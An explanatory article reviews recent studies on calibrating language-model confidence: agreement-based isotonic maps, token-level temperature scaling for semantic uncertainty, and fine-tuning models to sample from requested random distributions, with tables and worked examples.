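Users of a language model often have questions but no labels showing whether the model's answers are correct. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, replace these labels with agreement between two answers from the same model. If 80% of a model's fresh answers would agree with its first one, a single fresh answer has an 80% chance of agreeing. One comparison is weak evidence about a particular question, but the average over many questions with similar scores estimates how consistent the model is. The researchers fit isotonic regression to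 these comparisons.

They applied this map to two scores. One is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the whole response. The other comes from a small model trained to predict agreement from the language model's internal features. They tested nine reasoning models on mathematics and six of them on question answering, then repeated the tests with calibration data from a different source. The table gives ECE in per cent.

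| Test | Unscaled token probabilities | Map on token probabilities: matched, shifted | Map on learned score: matched, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10.1 | 4.5, 14.0 | 4.6, 9.5 |
| Question answering | 29.0 | 9.4, 18.0 | 11.9, 15.7 |
| Languages | 13.5 | not reported, 8.1 | not reported, 7.6 |

In mathematics, the shift was between GSM8K, a set of English word problems, and PolyMath, which has problems in many languages. A map fitted on one collection made the token probabilities on the other worse than using no map. The two collections differ greatly in difficulty for some models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, solved 86.9% of the GSM8K problems but only 46.0% of those from PolyMath. Among the three question-answering collections, a map fitted on a different collection still removed 38% of the error, compared with 68% for one fitted on the same collection. The language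 tests split PolyMath into groups, such as Romance languages and the rest, and the maps still helped across these shifts.

These shift tests don't include temperature scaling, but they show that shift can harm a flexible map in language models too. Part of the error has a different source, since a model's answers can agree with each other and still be wrong. The method's theoretical guarantee covers only agreement and requires matching data. Halving the guaranteed error takes at least 64 times as many questions.

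Zollo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with isotonic regression on matched data. The two performed similarly on the learned score, but isotonic regression was significantly better on the token probabilities. The second result bears on the limits of a single scalar. A long response can have a high geometric mean token probability even when its answer is usually wrong, and a temperature cannot move a score from above 50% to below it. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered only 21.5% of the trivia questions correctly, so correcting a score of 70% on such a question would have required an offset.

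### One temperature for the meaning of an answer

A free-form answer has no single probability, because "Shylock" and "Shylock in The Merchant of Venice" are the same answer in different words. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) draw ten answers to each question and use a second language model to group those with the same meaning. The simplest of their seven confidence measures is the share of answers in the largest group. If seven of the ten answers mean Shylock, the confidence is 70%.

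They fit one temperature to the token probabilities of known correct answers, using about 60,000 questions from each dataset, then draw the ten answers at that temperature. TriviaQA and Natural Questions require the model to answer from memory, while SQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer. The table shows calibration error in per cent for the simplest measure, using bins with equal numbers of predictions.

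| Dataset and model | Fitted T | Error listed for T = 1 | Error listed for T = 0.5 | Error at fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.26 | 18.4 | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.80 | 30.8 | 16.5 | 8.0 |
| TriviaQA, Ministral 8B | 1.18 | 17.5 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.00 | 35.6 | 15.8 | 5.7 |
| Natural Questions, Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.41 | 48.7 | 31.9 | 15.5 |
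| Natural Questions, Ministral 8B | 1.70 | 30.0 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| SQuAD, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.38 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| SQuAD, Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.75 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| SQuAD, Ministral 8B | 1.09 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 10.4 |

The labels on the two fixed-temperature columns appear to be swapped. A lower temperature makes the ten answers agree more often, so an overconfident model should do worse at 0.5 than at 1, but the listed errors on TriviaQA and Natural Questions are much lower at 0.5. Ministral's fitted temperature on TriviaQA was exactly 1.00 for five of the seven measures, yet for four of those five, the error at the fitted temperature is within 0.1 points of the one listed for 0.5.

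If the labels are swapped, the gain from fitting a temperature is smaller than it looks but still large. For Qwen on Natural Questions, fitting would have lowered the unscaled model's error to 15.5% from 31.9% rather than 48.7%.

On SQuAD, the fitted temperature did worse than both fixed ones for all three models, sometimes only slightly and sometimes clearly. Shift can't be the reason, because the validation and test questions came from the same dataset. The models got about 95% of these questions right, and temperatures above 1 made their answers agree too rarely. Lamb and colleagues had fitted the temperature to the probabilities of individual tokens but judged it by the agreement between whole answers, and this choice of objective led to a poor fitted value.

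Lamb and colleagues justify refitting the temperature on each dataset by comparing it to ordinary practice, in which engineers adapt a general model to a particular field with a small amount of data. Temperature scaling is the simplest such adaptation, since it fits only one number. Llama's fitted temperature was 1.26 on TriviaQA and 2.00 on Natural Questions, which gives some support for refitting. However, they did not test a temperature fitted on one dataset on another, so their study doesn't measure how much refitting helps. The temperature also depended on the confidence measure, because they chose the fitting loss separately for each measure. For Qwen on TriviaQA alone, it ranged from 1.32 to 2.07.

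Lamb and colleagues also argue for a single temperature over two more flexible maps. One gives every token in the vocabulary its own slope and offset, and the other uses a small network to set a temperature at each position in the text. On Natural Questions with Qwen, the two maps had errors of 31.4% and 31.5%, about twice the error with one temperature. They argue that flexible maps improve their training loss by fitting common words and punctuation, which have little to do with whether an answer is right. The second map often reached a training loss near zero, which supports this view.

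The comparison with the first map is less convincing. The map's errors for Llama and Qwen were within about a point of those listed for T = 0.5, which are probably the unscaled model's errors. The researchers trained the map with a step size a tenth of the one they used for the temperature, so training may hardly have changed it.

### Temperature when a model writes text

Software can generate text at one temperature and compute an answer's confidence from the same logits at another, so users can raise the first to get more varied prose without spoiling the calibration. The temperature used to generate text affects the confidence only when confidence is measured by agreement among sampled answers, as in the study by Lamb and colleagues.

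Although a higher temperature makes each single prediction more uncertain, Mattei and Loureiro show with a two-token example that it can lower the entropy of the whole text. To see how, suppose a model writes two words. The first is "a" with probability 90% and "the" with probability 10%. After "a", it chooses among 100 nouns with equal probability, and after "the", it always writes "end". The entropy of the text is

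entropy of the first word + probability of "a" × ln 100

At T = 1 the entropy is 0.33 + 0.9 × 4.61 = 4.47. At T = 2 the odds in favour of "a" fall from 9 to 3, so its probability is 75%, and the entropy falls to 0.56 + 0.75 × 4.61 = 4.02. The first word is less predictable, but the model more often picks the one that makes the second word certain. The 100 nouns were already equally likely, so the higher temperature adds no entropy to the choice among them.

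Sometimes a user wants answers that follow a particular distribution. Someone who asks for a random number from 1 to 10, for example, expects each number to be equally likely. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for random numbers from named distributions and drew 1,000 answers to each request. Here, "calibration" means that the model's probabilities match the requested distribution, not how often its answers are right.

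They then fine-tuned the models on requests of this kind. This cut the typical distance between the samples and the target by a factor of two to four, both on types of distribution left out of the training and on new settings of familiar types. No single temperature let an original model match its fine-tuned versions on both the share of valid numbers and closeness to the target. Even when the researchers picked the best temperature for each request after seeing the results, only one original model, Qwen3-0.6B, did better than its fine-tuned versions.

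That last comparison rules out a poorly fitted temperature as the explanation, because no fitting procedure could do better than choosing the temperature with hindsight. The remaining error comes from the limits of a single scalar. Suppose a model is asked for a random number from 1 to 10 and gives "7" a logit of 5, each of the other nine numbers a logit of 2, and each of 30,000 unsuitable tokens a logit of −10.

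| Temperature | "7" | Each other number | All unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.6% | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 1.1% | 84.7% |

At T = 2, "7" is still 4.5 times as likely as any other number, and the model usually doesn't give a valid number. A temperature low enough to exclude the unsuitable tokens leaves "7" far too common. Fine-tuning can raise the probability of the other nine numbers without raising that of the rest of the vocabulary.

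The fine-tuned models also gave more varied answers to ordinary requests, such as naming a city, except for the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models, whose answers became less varied. For Qwen3-14B, the share of distinct answers among 100 rose from 11% to 49% with the more effective of the two training methods. Many models got worse at arithmetic word problems. Baldelli and colleagues point out that when someone can write the distribution down, a random number generator is exact and takes less computation. They recommend fine-tuning for requests where nobody can list the valid answers in advance.
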